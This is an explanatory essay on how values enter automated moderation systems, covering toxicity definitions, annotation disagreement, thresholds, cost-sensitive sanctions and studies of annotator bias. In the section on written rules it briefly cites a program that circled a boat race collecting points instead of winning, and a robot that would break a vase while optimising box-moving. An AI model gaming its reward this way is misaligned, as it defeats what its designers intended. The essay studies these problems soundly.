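# Value specification in AI systems that judge and sanction conduct in online communities

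## How automated systems judge and punish conduct, and where values enter

Automated moderation uses software to judge what people write, say or do in an online community, and to act on that judgment. Games use it on chat, news sites on comments, and social platforms on posts and accounts. The software may impose a sanction, meaning any penalty on a person or account, such as a message removal, warning, mute, suspension or ban. Or it may only refer the message to a human moderator, who decides what to do.

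Few players defend some of the conduct these systems look for, such as phishing links and death threats. Much of the rest involves contested norms, which are standards that informed members of the same community disagree on. For example, some players see insults between competitors as part of the sport, while others see them as a reason to stop playing. Software cannot apply such a norm until somebody has settled it, and people do this piecemeal, through rules, definitions, labels, thresholds and penalties. This work is called value specification, which means stating what a system should treat as right, wrong or better.

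Suppose a player loses a round and an opponent types "uninstall, you're trash". The opponent is telling the player to quit the game, but the message contains no slur, threat or swear word. Whether the opponent loses access to chat depends on a series of decisions, most of which people made long before the match.

### The rule and its categories

Xbox's *community standards* permit trash talk and forbid harassment, with examples of each. One acceptable line mocks an opponent's "potato aim" and ends with "Get wrecked." The unacceptable version adds a profanity at the start and the word "trash" at the end, and a reader cannot tell which addition made the difference. Harassment covers behaviour that is "personalized, disruptive, or likely to make someone feel unwelcome or unsafe", and a single message can be enough. Our message looks like harassment under that wording. But Xbox also accepts telling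 an opponent to get good before coming back, and a moderator relying on that example could let the message pass as banter about the game. The company's policy staff decided where trash talk becomes harassment, but whoever applies the standards has to guess how broadly to read the examples.

To train a classifier, a developer turns rules into categories. In *Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat*, Yang, Grenon-Godbout and Rabbany (2023) describe ToxBuster, which the games company Ubisoft built for chat in *Rainbow Six Siege* and *For Honor*. They adapted their categories from a framework by the Fair Play Alliance, an industry group. The category "Insults and Flaming" covers any insult or attack on a player or team that is not about identity. The definition has no exception for banter, so an insult meant as a joke still counts as toxic.

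*CONDA* (Weld, Huang and colleagues, 2021) is a set of labelled chat from the game *Dota 2*. Under its guidelines, annotators (the people who label examples for training or testing a model) count a message as explicitly toxic if its intent is to insult or humiliate, or to make others want to "quit the game". "Uninstall" fits that last criterion almost literally. The team also decided that "ez", short for "easy", which players type after a win, was an implied slur on the losers' ability. Nobody outside the project had a say in that decision, and every model trained on the data inherits it.

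### What Perspective's definition leaves to the annotator

The most widely used definition of toxicity in this field comes from Perspective API, a free service that scores text by how likely people are to find it rude, hateful or abusive. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, trace the project to a meeting between its developers and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. The developers concluded from the meeting that abuse drives people out of conversations, and built that idea into the definition. According to Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, a comment is toxic when it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make someone leave a discussion".

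Annotators must interpret almost every word of that definition for themselves. What counts as "rude" or "disrespectful" depends on the group, and friends who regularly insult each other have different manners from strangers. "Unreasonable" could cover a polite post with a bad argument in it. "Likely" has no number attached. "Someone" might mean the target, a typical reader or the most sensitive reader. To judge whether a comment would make someone "leave a discussion", annotators must predict behaviour that nobody checks, and the phrase fits games poorly because a player can mute the chat and keep playing. The word "comment" also assumes that a single piece of text can be judged by itself.

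The annotators' instructions were looser still, covering a comment that was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the public definition requires both rudeness and a likely departure, while the instructions accept either. An annotator who found "uninstall, you're trash" rude but thought no gamer would ever quit over it should have labelled it non-toxic under the definition and toxic under the instructions. Hartmann and colleagues also doubt that toxicity makes people leave, citing an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after toxic posts were removed from their feeds. Abuse may still drive some people away, but the result suggests that the same post repels some readers and engages others, in which case toxicity depends partly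 on the reader.

### Turning disagreement into a label

For Perspective's early training data, crowd workers rated comments on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the surrounding conversation. According to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), Jigsaw later used three to ten raters per comment and labeled each comment with the fraction who called it toxic. If six of ten did, the label was 0.6, which preserved some of the disagreement among raters.

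Ubisoft had three people label each line and used the majority label, the answer with the most votes. The research team settled ties in favour of the most severe category, which meant treating an understated label as a worse mistake than an overstated one. With eight toxic categories and a harmless one, three annotators can easily give three different answers. If one chose "Hate and Harassment" for our message, another chose "Insults and Flaming" and the third thought it harmless, the line would enter the training data as hate and harassment on one person's judgment.

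Researchers usually report how far annotators agreed, and they need a measure that discounts luck. Two people who each call a fifth of all lines toxic at random will still agree on 68% of lines (0.2 × 0.2 where both say toxic, plus 0.8 × 0.8 where both say harmless). Kappa subtracts that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two annotators agree on 84% of lines, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Fleiss' kappa, a version for larger groups, was 0.54 for Ubisoft's *Rainbow Six Siege* annotators and 0.47 for those on *For Honor*.

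A low kappa may come from carelessness, vague instructions or a real difference over values, and it is impossible to tell which from the number alone. A higher kappa is not always better, either. In a trial round for CONDA, kappa was 0.755 among six annotators and 0.785 among the four who played games, so Weld and colleagues had only players label the full set, on the grounds that the others did not know the slang. That reason is persuasive for "ez", but non-players can understand "Uninstall, you're trash", and excluding them decides whose sense of decency counts when such lines are labeled. Ubisoft also selected its annotators. They had to have played the game against other people for at least 16 hours in the past year, and a pilot test kept those who accepted a common definition of toxicity.

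### From model to score

Training fits a model to the labels, so that it gives new messages roughly the answer those annotators would have given. The developers decide what other information it receives. Perspective scores each text alone. ToxBuster also receives the earlier chat, who wrote each line, and whether it went to the team or to everybody, which could help to separate an exchange between friends from an unprovoked attack. Adding earlier chat raised its F1, an average of the precision and recall explained below, from 77% to 82%. Ubisoft's annotators also saw that chat but not the events of the match, so neither they nor the model had information on whether the target had just deliberately played to lose.

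Toxicity scores are easy to misread. Rieder and Skop stress that a Perspective score expresses likelihood, not severity, so a mild insult that everybody recognises as an insult can score higher than a veiled threat. The meaning of that likelihood is also unclear. Jigsaw's guidance treats a score of 0.9 as meaning that nine in ten people would call the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reply that scores do not track agreement among readers, because Jigsaw normalised them against a set of comments that was half toxic and half not, a mixture found on no real forum.

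### The threshold

The threshold is the score above which the system acts. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are violations, and recall is the share of all violations that the system flags. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall. Yang and colleagues tested Perspective on *Rainbow Six Siege* chat with a threshold of 0.7. Measured against annotators' labels, it had a precision of 75% and a recall of 24%, so it missed about three-quarters of the toxic lines.

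Precision also depends on how common violations are, and even an accurate detector can have low precision when violations are rare. If 100 of 10,000 messages break the rule, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of both violations and harmless messages, it catches 95 violations but also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless messages. Only 95 of the 590 flagged messages, about 16%, are violations. To raise precision to 90% without losing recall, the detector would have to wrongly flag only one in a thousand harmless messages.

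If 32% of lines were toxic, as in Ubisoft's annotated *Rainbow Six Siege* chat, about 90% of the same detector's flags would be correct. Ubisoft's team deliberately included more matches with heavy chat or a reported player. That is a sensible way to collect examples of abuse, but a detector's precision on such a sample will be higher than in chat where abuse is rarer.

Measured precision also depends on the labels. Yang and colleagues reviewed 100 lines that ToxBuster had flagged but the annotators had not, and only 25 were clearly harmless. Another 42 had sexual content that might border on harassment, and 21 mentioned racial groups in ways open to debate, so most of the supposed errors were disagreements about the norm.

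Whoever manages the moderators' workload often sets the threshold. ModsysML's *Google*, a page of integration notes that reproduces Jigsaw's guidance to developers, ties the choice to staffing: a site with few moderators might hold back only comments that score 0.9 or more, while a large publisher could have people read every comment and spend longer on those scoring between 0.3 and 0.7. This choice can amount to changing the rules. When set to 90% precision, ToxBuster caught 67% of spam in *Rainbow Six Siege*, 1.2% of insults and 0.3% of threats, so an insult such as "Uninstall, you're trash" would very probably go through. Ubisoft's categories cover all three, but at that setting the company would in effect be enforcing a rule against spam.

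### From a flagged message to a punished account

Each site that uses Perspective decides what to do with the scores. Some sites use them to sort comments for human moderators. Coral, a commenting system that many newspapers use, warns people before they post. A site could also delete comments automatically, but Jigsaw's Conversation AI team advised against that because "the models make too many errors". The guidance also rules out using scores to judge a person's character. The advice against automation matters more for systems that punish than for systems that flag. With automatic muting, the 495 false flags in the worked example would be wrongful mutes rather than extra work for a human reviewer.

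Punishing players, rather than just flagging messages, also requires a rule for how much abuse makes a player abusive. Over one week of *Rainbow Six Siege*, ToxBuster flagged 29% of all players at 90% precision per line, and 8% even at 99.9%. A company that sanctioned everyone with a flag would therefore punish a large share of its players. Yang and colleagues suggested a cut-off of about five flagged lines in a match, because that was the average for players whom others had reported for chat more than three times. This cut-off applies the tolerance of people who file reports to everyone, including the roughly 6% of unreported players it would catch.

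They also found that ToxBuster had flagged 82% of the players reported for chat. They took this as a sign of high precision from the players' point of view, but it measures recall. By the same figures, only about 15% of the flagged players had been reported for chat. Some of the others must have offended people who did not report them, or who gave a different reason because they were allowed only one, but the overlap with players' own complaints is still much smaller than 82% suggests. The system later went into service, and *Unified Game Moderation* (Yang, Tullo and Rabbany, 2025) reports that it found an average of 50 players per game per day whose behaviour was sanctionable.

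Other systems keep a behaviour score for each account, a running number built from reports, penalties or play data that affects how the account is treated. Xbox uses something similar. Each enforcement adds strikes according to severity, and strikes stay on the record for six months. People chose those weights and that period, and their choices mean that identical messages can have different consequences for different people. Under the most severe penalty, permanent suspension, a player loses all game licences, remaining subscription time and any account balance.

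### Appeal, and what European law requires

Suppose the writer of our message loses chat for a week and appeals. If the two players are friends and the reviewer, reading the whole conversation, sees a joke, the sanction was an application error, a decision that misapplied the rule in force. But the writer may have meant it, and may believe that this is how people talk in competitive games. If the rule forbids it, the reviewer should uphold the sanction, and the writer's objection to the rule has no effect. The reversal rate, the share of decided appeals in which the original decision is overturned, is therefore a better measure of mistakes than of whether the rule deserves support.

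In the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to give users reasons for a sanction, offer an internal appeal and publish figures on their moderation. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) describes a right to contest decisions on both content and accounts, including "shadow bans", where a platform makes a user's posts less visible. Users can also turn to out-of-court settlement bodies. The law regulates the norms themselves much less. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms, rather than to remove content reported as illegal.

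### When the definition moves into a prompt

When a company revises its rules, a classifier trained on the old ones does not update itself. Ubisoft split threats into life-threatening and other kinds and made sexual content a separate category, which left its old labels out of date. To extend the new scheme to other languages, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, relabel fifteen existing datasets. They kept only the lines on which the model and the original annotators agreed about whether the text was toxic. This removed between 10% and 69% of lines, depending on the dataset. The method is cheap and works for clear cases. But it discards the disputed lines, so the next classifier is trained on few of the messages on which people need a ruling. The team planned to have moderators review the discarded lines but did not get that far.

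A policy prompt is a written policy given to a language model at the moment of decision. It replaces training on labelled examples, so it avoids relabelling, and platforms are now moving to this method. Jigsaw is closing Perspective, which handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. The service gained a new multilingual model (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022, *A New Generation of Perspective API*), and AI companies came to use it to test their chatbots for offensive output, as its engineering manager said in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the end date, cites advances in AI and less demand for a standalone tool, and offers clients no direct help in migrating. Staff at Discourse, which makes forum software, recommend general language models as the replacement.

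Using such models immediately changes who specifies the values, though how faithfully they follow a policy has to be tested. Hartmann and colleagues observe that whoever writes the policy prompt chooses the definition, and that people track prompt versions no more carefully than they tracked model versions. A forum owner who types "remove insults, allow friendly banter" is making decisions that Jigsaw's researchers and their crowd workers used to make. The model still determines whether a comment such as "uninstall, you're trash" counts as friendly.

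## Whose standard the system should enforce: the arguments and the written rules

Forum members who disagree with the owner's policy prompt may ask what right the owner has to settle a contested norm for everyone. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, raised the same question about AI in general. Reasonable people hold conflicting beliefs about value. Even someone who had found the true moral theory could not convince everyone else by evidence and argument, and an AI built on that theory would impose it on people who reject it. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people can accept as fair while they still disagree about morality.

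A moderation system could enforce any of at least five standards: the platform's written rules, the opinion of most users, the opinion of the people the speech targets, the norms of the local community, or whatever a fair procedure decides.

### The case for and against each candidate

People can read a written rule in advance. A player who knows that slurs lead to a ban can avoid one, and a reviewer hearing an appeal can check the decision against the text. The platform also has to answer to regulators for what happens on its servers. But a company may write its rules to please advertisers or to save itself work, and publishing a rule makes it predictable without making it fair. Following any text too literally is also risky. Gabriel recalls a program that was supposed to win a boat race but instead circled endlessly, collecting points. A filter that deleted the word "kill" from the chat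 of a shooting game would fail in a similar way.

Following majority opinion gives every user equal weight and lets more people live under rules they would have chosen. But the users who suffer abuse may be a minority. Gabriel warns against automatically counting preferences about how other people should behave, some of which are malicious. If most players of a game enjoy humiliating the losers, a majority standard would allow it. Preferences also adapt to circumstances, so a player who has put up with insults for years may sincerely say they are no problem.

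The people whom the speech targets suffer most of the harm, and they often recognise slurs that others miss. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people with experience of harassment were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic. That could mean that they recognise abuse better or that they tolerate less rudeness, and how much weight their answers deserve depends on which it is. Members of a targeted group also disagree with each other. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) describes varied attitudes to reclaimed language, which is the use of slurs among members of the group they target. Enforcing the targets' standard also lets one party to a dispute decide it, so a player who lost a game could have the winner muted for typing "ez". It seems more reasonable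 to give targets a large say in writing the rule and to let somebody else apply it.

Local norms can fit the setting. An insult taken as affection among old teammates would be cruel in a support group. People who dislike a community's manners can also often leave. On Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers, each server sets its own rules. Muralidharan, Ahn and Truong (2026), in *Federating Governance*, collected 28,910 rules from 6,660 servers and found that harassment, hate speech and illegal content were the main concerns on servers of every size. They also found that larger servers have longer rules that are harder to read. Most servers seem to have kept basic protections even though they are free to drop them.

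The local community is harder to identify when a game puts ten strangers together for half an hour. A community can also oppress some of its own members, and Gabriel argues that wide support within a society does not make an oppressive practice acceptable. Even moderators of the same community disagree. *The Gray Area* (2026) reports that about one in seven moderation cases on Reddit involves conflicting decisions. Much of this conflict is probably human moderators correcting bots' mistakes, since bots account for 87% of these cases but only 44% of all moderation actions, and routine corrections outnumber difficult calls.

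The remaining candidate is a fair procedure. Gabriel borrows one version from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing principles without knowing who they would be. Someone who might turn out to be the joker, the target or the player muted by mistake would probably want protection from threats and a right of appeal. It is hard to say what that person would decide about "uninstall, you're trash". An actual vote would give an answer, and Gabriel thinks it would also make the rule legitimate, because people would have endorsed it. The Tribunal in *League of Legends*, where players voted on reported cases, was a partial attempt at this.

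However, votes can fail to produce a consistent answer, as theorists since Condorcet have shown. Suppose three equal groups of players vote on what should happen to the writer of our message. The first group prefers doing nothing, then a warning, then a mute. The second prefers a warning, then a mute, then nothing. The third prefers a mute, then nothing, then a warning, because it considers warnings pointless. Two groups out of three prefer nothing to a warning, two prefer a warning to a mute, and two prefer a mute to nothing. Every option loses to another, so whoever sets the order of the votes can determine the result. Somebody must also decide who can vote, and a vote limited to account holders would exclude people who closed their accounts because of abuse.

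These candidates are more compatible than they seem, because a vote or a consultation with targets still has to produce something a system can apply, usually a text. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise argues for principles that come from a fair social process and may vary with local customs. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) proposes criteria for judging such principles, including clarity, coherence and whether everyone subject to them could accept them. The most defensible arrangement is probably to judge individual cases by a written rule and to write that rule through a fair process. Whether that works depends on how much a written rule can settle.

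### Could the system serve several standards at once?

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that serve people with different values instead of one average person. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of model. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. A steerable model adopts whatever perspective its user specifies. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a particular population would.

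A chatbot can explain several views of trash talk, but a moderation system has to mute the player or not. Presenting every reasonable view might help a human reviewer, but it does not settle whether to mute the player. Matching a population's answers would be worse. If 40% of players would mute the writer of a message, the system would randomly mute the writers of identical messages 40% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues themselves consider randomness undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control.

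Steerability is more useful, because one model could apply a different policy in each community. Somebody still has to decide which policies are acceptable, since a forum might ask for one that permits hate speech. It is also difficult to check that a model has adopted a policy. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared language models on organisations' decisions and found that, in one domain, models had similar accuracy even though some followed the organisation's way of deciding much more closely than others. Two systems could therefore agree on easy test cases while following different values, and then disagree on harder ones.

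### Why every rule has gaps

A rule for a moderation system resembles a contract with an employee. Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what should happen in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that complete contracts are routinely impossible, and that the goals people give to AI systems are incomplete for similar reasons. Drafters cannot foresee every case, and covering the ones they do foresee takes time and money. Some relevant facts cannot be verified, such as, perhaps, whether two players in a game chat are friends. Drafters also leave terms vague on purpose, as a platform might to stop players from writing insults that stay just within the rules.

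Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a worker whose contract pays for each box carried across a room and does not mention vases. When a vase appears in the way, the worker walks around it, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over. The worker knows that breaking the vase could mean a bill, a bad reputation or a guilty conscience, so treats "don't break things" as an implied term. If the boxes contained urgently needed medical equipment, the worker might rightly ignore the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need to be able to predict what a community would punish, whatever its norms are, because a fixed list of norms would be as incomplete as the contract.

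That solution is harder to apply to moderation because a moderation system imposes penalties itself, while the worker only predicts penalties that other people impose. After a few years, the record of what the community punishes will consist partly of the system's own decisions. If the system keeps muting players for "ez", the record will show that the community punishes "ez", and a new model trained on it will learn to do the same. People outside the system therefore have to keep deciding what the norm is, even when software applies it well.

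### What games' codes of conduct contain

Most multiplayer games on Steam, the largest marketplace for PC games, do not have a separate code of conduct. Jiang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Codes of Conduct for Online Safety in Video Games at Scale*, searched for these codes with a GPT-4o search model and sorted their passages by topic with a smaller language model. They found codes for 350 of 9,586 multiplayer titles, or 3.7%. Some companies use one code for several games, so the 350 titles shared 261 different documents. The search covered official pages in English and excluded rules inside terms of service, so many of the other games probably have some rules about conduct.

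The codes largely forbid the same conduct. In every genre, at least 90% of games with a code addressed harassment and threats, and at least 81% addressed hate and discrimination. To see how game-specific the wording was, the researchers extracted key phrases, such as those naming protected groups or forbidden exploits, and measured how similar their meaning was to that of phrases in other games' codes. Passages on hate and harassment were the least distinctive, and many just listed protected characteristics. Passages on disruptive play and unauthorised trading were among the most distinctive. *World of Warships*, for example, forbids "intentionally exploiting the physics system". In a manual check, the extraction tool was right only about 75% of the time, so small differences in distinctiveness mean little.

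Standard wording is fine for slurs, which hardly need a separate definition in every game, but it is too uniform for insults, because players expect more aggression in a shooter than in a farming game for children. The codes also give little detail on enforcement: only 11% of passages on hate and discrimination mentioned a consequence, and 8% mentioned a way to report or detect violations. Jiang and colleagues add that companies rarely explain how much misconduct triggers a sanction. Developers who built a system from one of these codes would know which subjects to cover, but they would have to decide for themselves when banter becomes a violation and how severely to punish it.

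### How Reddit's rules spread

On Reddit, volunteer moderators write the rules of each community, or subreddit. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg, 2026) tracks those rules from 2011 to 2023, using 10,183 archived pages from 2,281 subreddits. For the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the rules into twelve categories and matched the majority label of three human coders 67% of the time. Agreement among the coders themselves, measured by kappa, was about 0.65, so people evidently disagree to some extent about what a rule is about, even before they judge whether anyone has broken it.

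Van Koevering and colleagues grouped subreddits into seven types by their combination of rules. Between 2011 and 2013, 37% to 51% of newly recorded subreddits had few rules of any kind. Later ones more often started with rules about civility or content. Existing subreddits moved towards heavier regulation 1,160 times and towards lighter regulation 796 times. The researchers call this trend irreversible, which is too strong because about two in five of these moves were towards lighter regulation.

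They also measured how often each category of rule changed, dividing the number of changes by the number of rules observed across all monthly snapshots. Rules about enforcement changed most, at 1.08, and rules on harassment and civility were among those that changed least, at 0.70. The researchers infer that communities struggle more with how to enforce rules than with what to regulate. That may be right, but 0.70 is still a lot of change for a supposedly settled norm. Each subreddit had only four or five snapshots on average, and some apparent changes could be labelling errors. A rule against harassment can also keep its wording for years while moderators change what they remove under it.

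The way rules spread weakens the idea that they express the will of the local community. Subreddits tended to copy basic rules from communities on similar topics, and some rules spread through shared moderators. Sharing users never made a subreddit significantly more likely to adopt another's rule. For *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities*, Kiene, Hwang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 40 leaders of subreddits, fan wikis and independent social media servers, and found that leaders adopt rules partly to solve problems and partly to make their community look legitimate or set it apart from others. Moderators may never have removed anything under a rule written for appearances, but a language model with that rule in its prompt would start enforcing it.

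### The rules moderators never wrote down

One can also infer a community's standard from what its moderators remove. Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Rule Book*, did this for 97 subreddits, using comments from 2016 and 2017, half of which moderators had removed. For each subreddit, they trained a model that splits a comment into two parts and predicts removal by adding the parts' separate scores. Because the model learns to score parts of comments, it can also score a single word or phrase, which shows what tends to get comments removed in that subreddit.

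In one comparison, ChatGPT predicted removals with an F1 score of 0.56 when it didn't know the subreddit, 0.70 when it had the subreddit's name and 0.68 when it had the official rules. A conventional model trained on each subreddit's past removals scored 0.81. The written rules thus appeared to add nothing beyond what the name provided.

The comparison is somewhat biased against the rules. With only the name, ChatGPT had to predict whether moderators would delete a comment, but with the rules it had to judge whether the rules prohibited the comment. It could have applied the rules correctly and still been marked wrong when moderators ignored them. The rules may also have been newer than the removals. The result is also weak evidence about today's language models.

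Rules did help in some subreddits. They raised ChatGPT's score from 0.32 to 0.48 in r/fantasyfootball and from 0.57 to 0.70 in r/Games, though the trained models scored 0.82 and 0.85 in those subreddits. In r/Games, moderators often removed criticism of game companies, which is hard to predict from general norms such as "Be civil". The researchers suppose the moderators thought these comments added nothing to the discussion.

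The word "mod", short for moderator, also strongly predicted removal. The researchers had chatbots write 50 comments that mentioned moderators without criticising them, and 16 of 60 subreddit models flagged all 50. In 16% of subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90% of the real comments containing the word. The 90% figure probably comes from the balanced sample, which had one removed comment for every comment left up. If so, it exaggerates the normal rate, because moderators typically remove about 5% of comments, or one for every 19 they leave up. A 90% removal rate in the sample, or odds of 9 to 1, would then correspond to odds of 9 to 19 in ordinary use, a removal rate of about 32%. That is still more than six times the usual rate, and a system trained on these decisions would learn to shield moderators from discussion whether or not anyone intended such a rule.

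Past removals are useful for finding gaps in a written rule, but they are a poor substitute for one because they include moderators' mistakes and self-interested decisions. A community could show its moderators a list of high-scoring phrases, ask which removals they would defend, and then write the answers into the rules.

### How sure the system must be

Even a clear rule leaves the system uncertain about particular messages. Let p be the probability that a message broke the rule, Cw the cost of a wrongful sanction and Cm the cost of a missed violation. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. If the system sanctions the writer, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)Cw. If it does nothing, the expected cost is pCm. A sanction is the better choice when

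(1 − p)Cw < pCm

Adding pCw to both sides gives Cw < p(Cw + Cm), so the system should sanction when

p > Cw / (Cw + Cm)

This is a simple case of the theory in Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), which covers decisions in which some errors are worse than others. If a wrongful suspension is nine times as bad as a missed insult, the two errors have weights of 9 and 1, and the threshold is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. Only the ratio matters, so weights of 90 and 10 give the same threshold. Among messages with a probability of exactly 0.9 of being insults, one suspension in ten will still be wrongful.

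The same system needs different probability thresholds for different sanctions. If wrongly hiding a message is as bad as wrongly leaving it up, the threshold for hiding is 0.5. If a wrongful permanent ban is 99 times as bad as a missed violation, the threshold for a ban is 0.99. No formula can determine how bad each error is. Someone who receives threats every week will weigh missed violations more heavily than someone who once lost an account by mistake, so the question of whose standard counts applies to these weights as well as to the rule.

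### When the score measures offence instead

The formula works only if p is the probability that the message broke the rule. Lecture slides from SLDS LMU, a statistics group in Munich, say the decision-maker needs the true probability or a classifier that can be trusted to provide it. Many toxicity scores are meant to measure something else. Jigsaw, for example, interprets a Perspective score as the share of people who would call the comment toxic. Its documentation, quoted in a developer's question on GitHub, gives "You are an idiot" as an example of a comment that might score 0.8.

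Suppose such scores are perfectly accurate and the threshold is 0.9. On a forum that bans all personal insults, "You are an idiot" is almost certainly a violation, so p is close to 1, but the system does nothing because the score is only 0.8. On another forum, the rules explicitly protect crude attacks on politicians, and somebody posts one that 95% of people find offensive. Here p is close to 0, but the system sanctions the writer. More training data would not fix either error, because the scores already accurately reflect the share of people who are offended.

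Even if the rule is majority opinion, the system shouldn't compare the share of people offended with its threshold for acting, because the same share can leave it more or less certain of a violation. Suppose a message is a violation if more than half of users find it toxic. If the system knew that the share was exactly 60%, it would be certain of a violation and should act at any threshold below 1. In practice, it has to estimate the share. With an estimate of 60% and a standard error of 10 percentage points, the probability that the true share exceeds half is about 84%, assuming normally distributed errors, which is too low for a threshold of 0.9. With the same estimate and a standard error of 5 points, the probability is about 98%, and the system should act.

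The two quantities are equal if the rule forbids any message that offends its recipient, and the recipient is like a random member of the group that rated the messages. But friends who trade insults are likely to take less offence than the average rater, and someone whose group is under attack may take more. Jury learning, which predicts how particular people would judge a message, may give a better estimate for a given recipient, but it does not establish what the rule forbids.

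A score that does estimate rule-breaking still needs the same correction as the figures for "mod" if half of its training messages were violations. If 5% of the messages being scored break the rule, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of about 0.32 that a message is a violation, far below the threshold for a suspension.

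## Annotation studies: who calls what toxic

Two annotators may label a message differently because one was careless, because they guessed differently about context neither could see, or because they read ambiguous instructions differently. They may also understand the message and the instructions the same way but hold different values. A developer can address the first three causes by replacing careless annotators, showing annotators the conversation, or rewriting the instructions. When values differ, somebody has to decide whose label counts.

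### Dialect and missing context

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two sets of tweets widely used to train detectors, one of about 25,000 and the other of about 100,000. They used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate the probability that it was in African American English (AAE), a dialect common among African Americans but not limited to them. That probability correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller set (0.42) and with "abusive" in the larger one (0.35). Its correlations with the hate-speech labels were much weaker (−0.06 and 0.14), so crowd workers mostly found these tweets rude rather than hateful.

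A model trained on the smaller set classified as offensive 46% of the AAE tweets that annotators had not labelled "offensive", compared with 9% of such tweets in white-aligned English. Those tweets could include ones labelled as hate speech, so the model may have made some of these errors by confusing two kinds of abuse rather than by judging harmless tweets too harshly. The same model rated tweets by self-identified African Americans as 1.5 times as likely to be offensive as tweets by white users. That comparison assumes both groups' tweets are equally toxic on average, which the researchers say they could not verify. Some words that mark a tweet as AAE are also swear words, so a strict rule against swearing would produce part of the same pattern even if every annotator knew the dialect well.

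The team then tested whether more context would change the labels. Five workers judged each of 1,351 tweets in each of three versions of the task. One version showed only the tweet, another added its likely dialect, and the third asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Workers said AAE tweets could be offensive to someone in 42.5% of judgments when they saw only the tweet, 33.1% when they also saw the dialect, and 30.1% when they were asked to consider race. They were also less often offended themselves when asked to consider race (18.0% instead of 26.9%), but seeing the dialect had no significant effect on this.

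Workers therefore chose some of the original labels because they lacked information. But workers could also tell from the extra instructions that race was relevant, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

### Beliefs, identity and experience

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism and answer questionnaires about their own attitudes. Five posts expressed anti-Black views, five were in African American English and five contained swearing. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist (r = −0.57), as did more conservative annotators (r = −0.44). Those who believed more strongly that hate speech does harm rated them as more racist (r = 0.53). Annotators' race mattered much less. Black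 annotators rated the posts slightly more offensive than white annotators did (3.85 vs. 3.59 out of 5), but the two groups' racism ratings did not differ significantly.

Racist beliefs account for about a quarter of the variation in how offensive people found the anti-Black posts (r = −0.51, which is squared to get the share of variation). Race accounts for about 1% when its effect is converted to the same scale.

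This comparison somewhat overstates how much beliefs matter. The scale measured resentment of minorities and denial of racial inequality, and one of the posts was "I don't get government benefits just for being white". The questionnaire and the ratings therefore partly measure the same attitude. People also filled in the questionnaire after rating the posts, and may have tried to make their answers consistent with their ratings. A second study, in which 173 annotators rated 571 posts, found associations in the same direction.

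Annotators with racist beliefs were more tolerant of some posts but harsher on posts in African American English, as were conservatives on the latter. A single cut-off from lenient to strict can't describe such a pattern, which is a problem for any system that lets users set their tolerance with one slider.

Kumar and colleagues had a much larger sample but asked less about beliefs. Each of their 17,280 participants rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five participants per comment. All five gave the same rating to only 15% of comments. The researchers chose many of the comments because people were likely to disagree about them, so disagreement is probably less common in ordinary conversation.

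They then estimated how each trait changed the odds of calling a random comment toxic, holding the other traits constant. The odds were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ people as for others, 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of abuse, and 1.13 times as high for racial and ethnic minorities. Gender made no significant difference. People who had seen others being abused had 0.78 times the odds of those who hadn't, perhaps because they were comparing the comments with worse ones.

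The largest difference was for people to whom religion was very important, whose odds of calling content toxic were 1.84 times those of people to whom it was not. Religious participants were especially likely to object to profanity and threats. A platform that gave more weight to the groups that flag most would therefore give extra weight to very religious people, which is probably not what most advocates of listening to affected groups intend.

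### Separate rater pools and the models trained on them

For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues recruited three pools of American annotators: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people in neither group. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 comments from news sites, for a total of 382,500 annotations. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest came from an identity-neutral sample.

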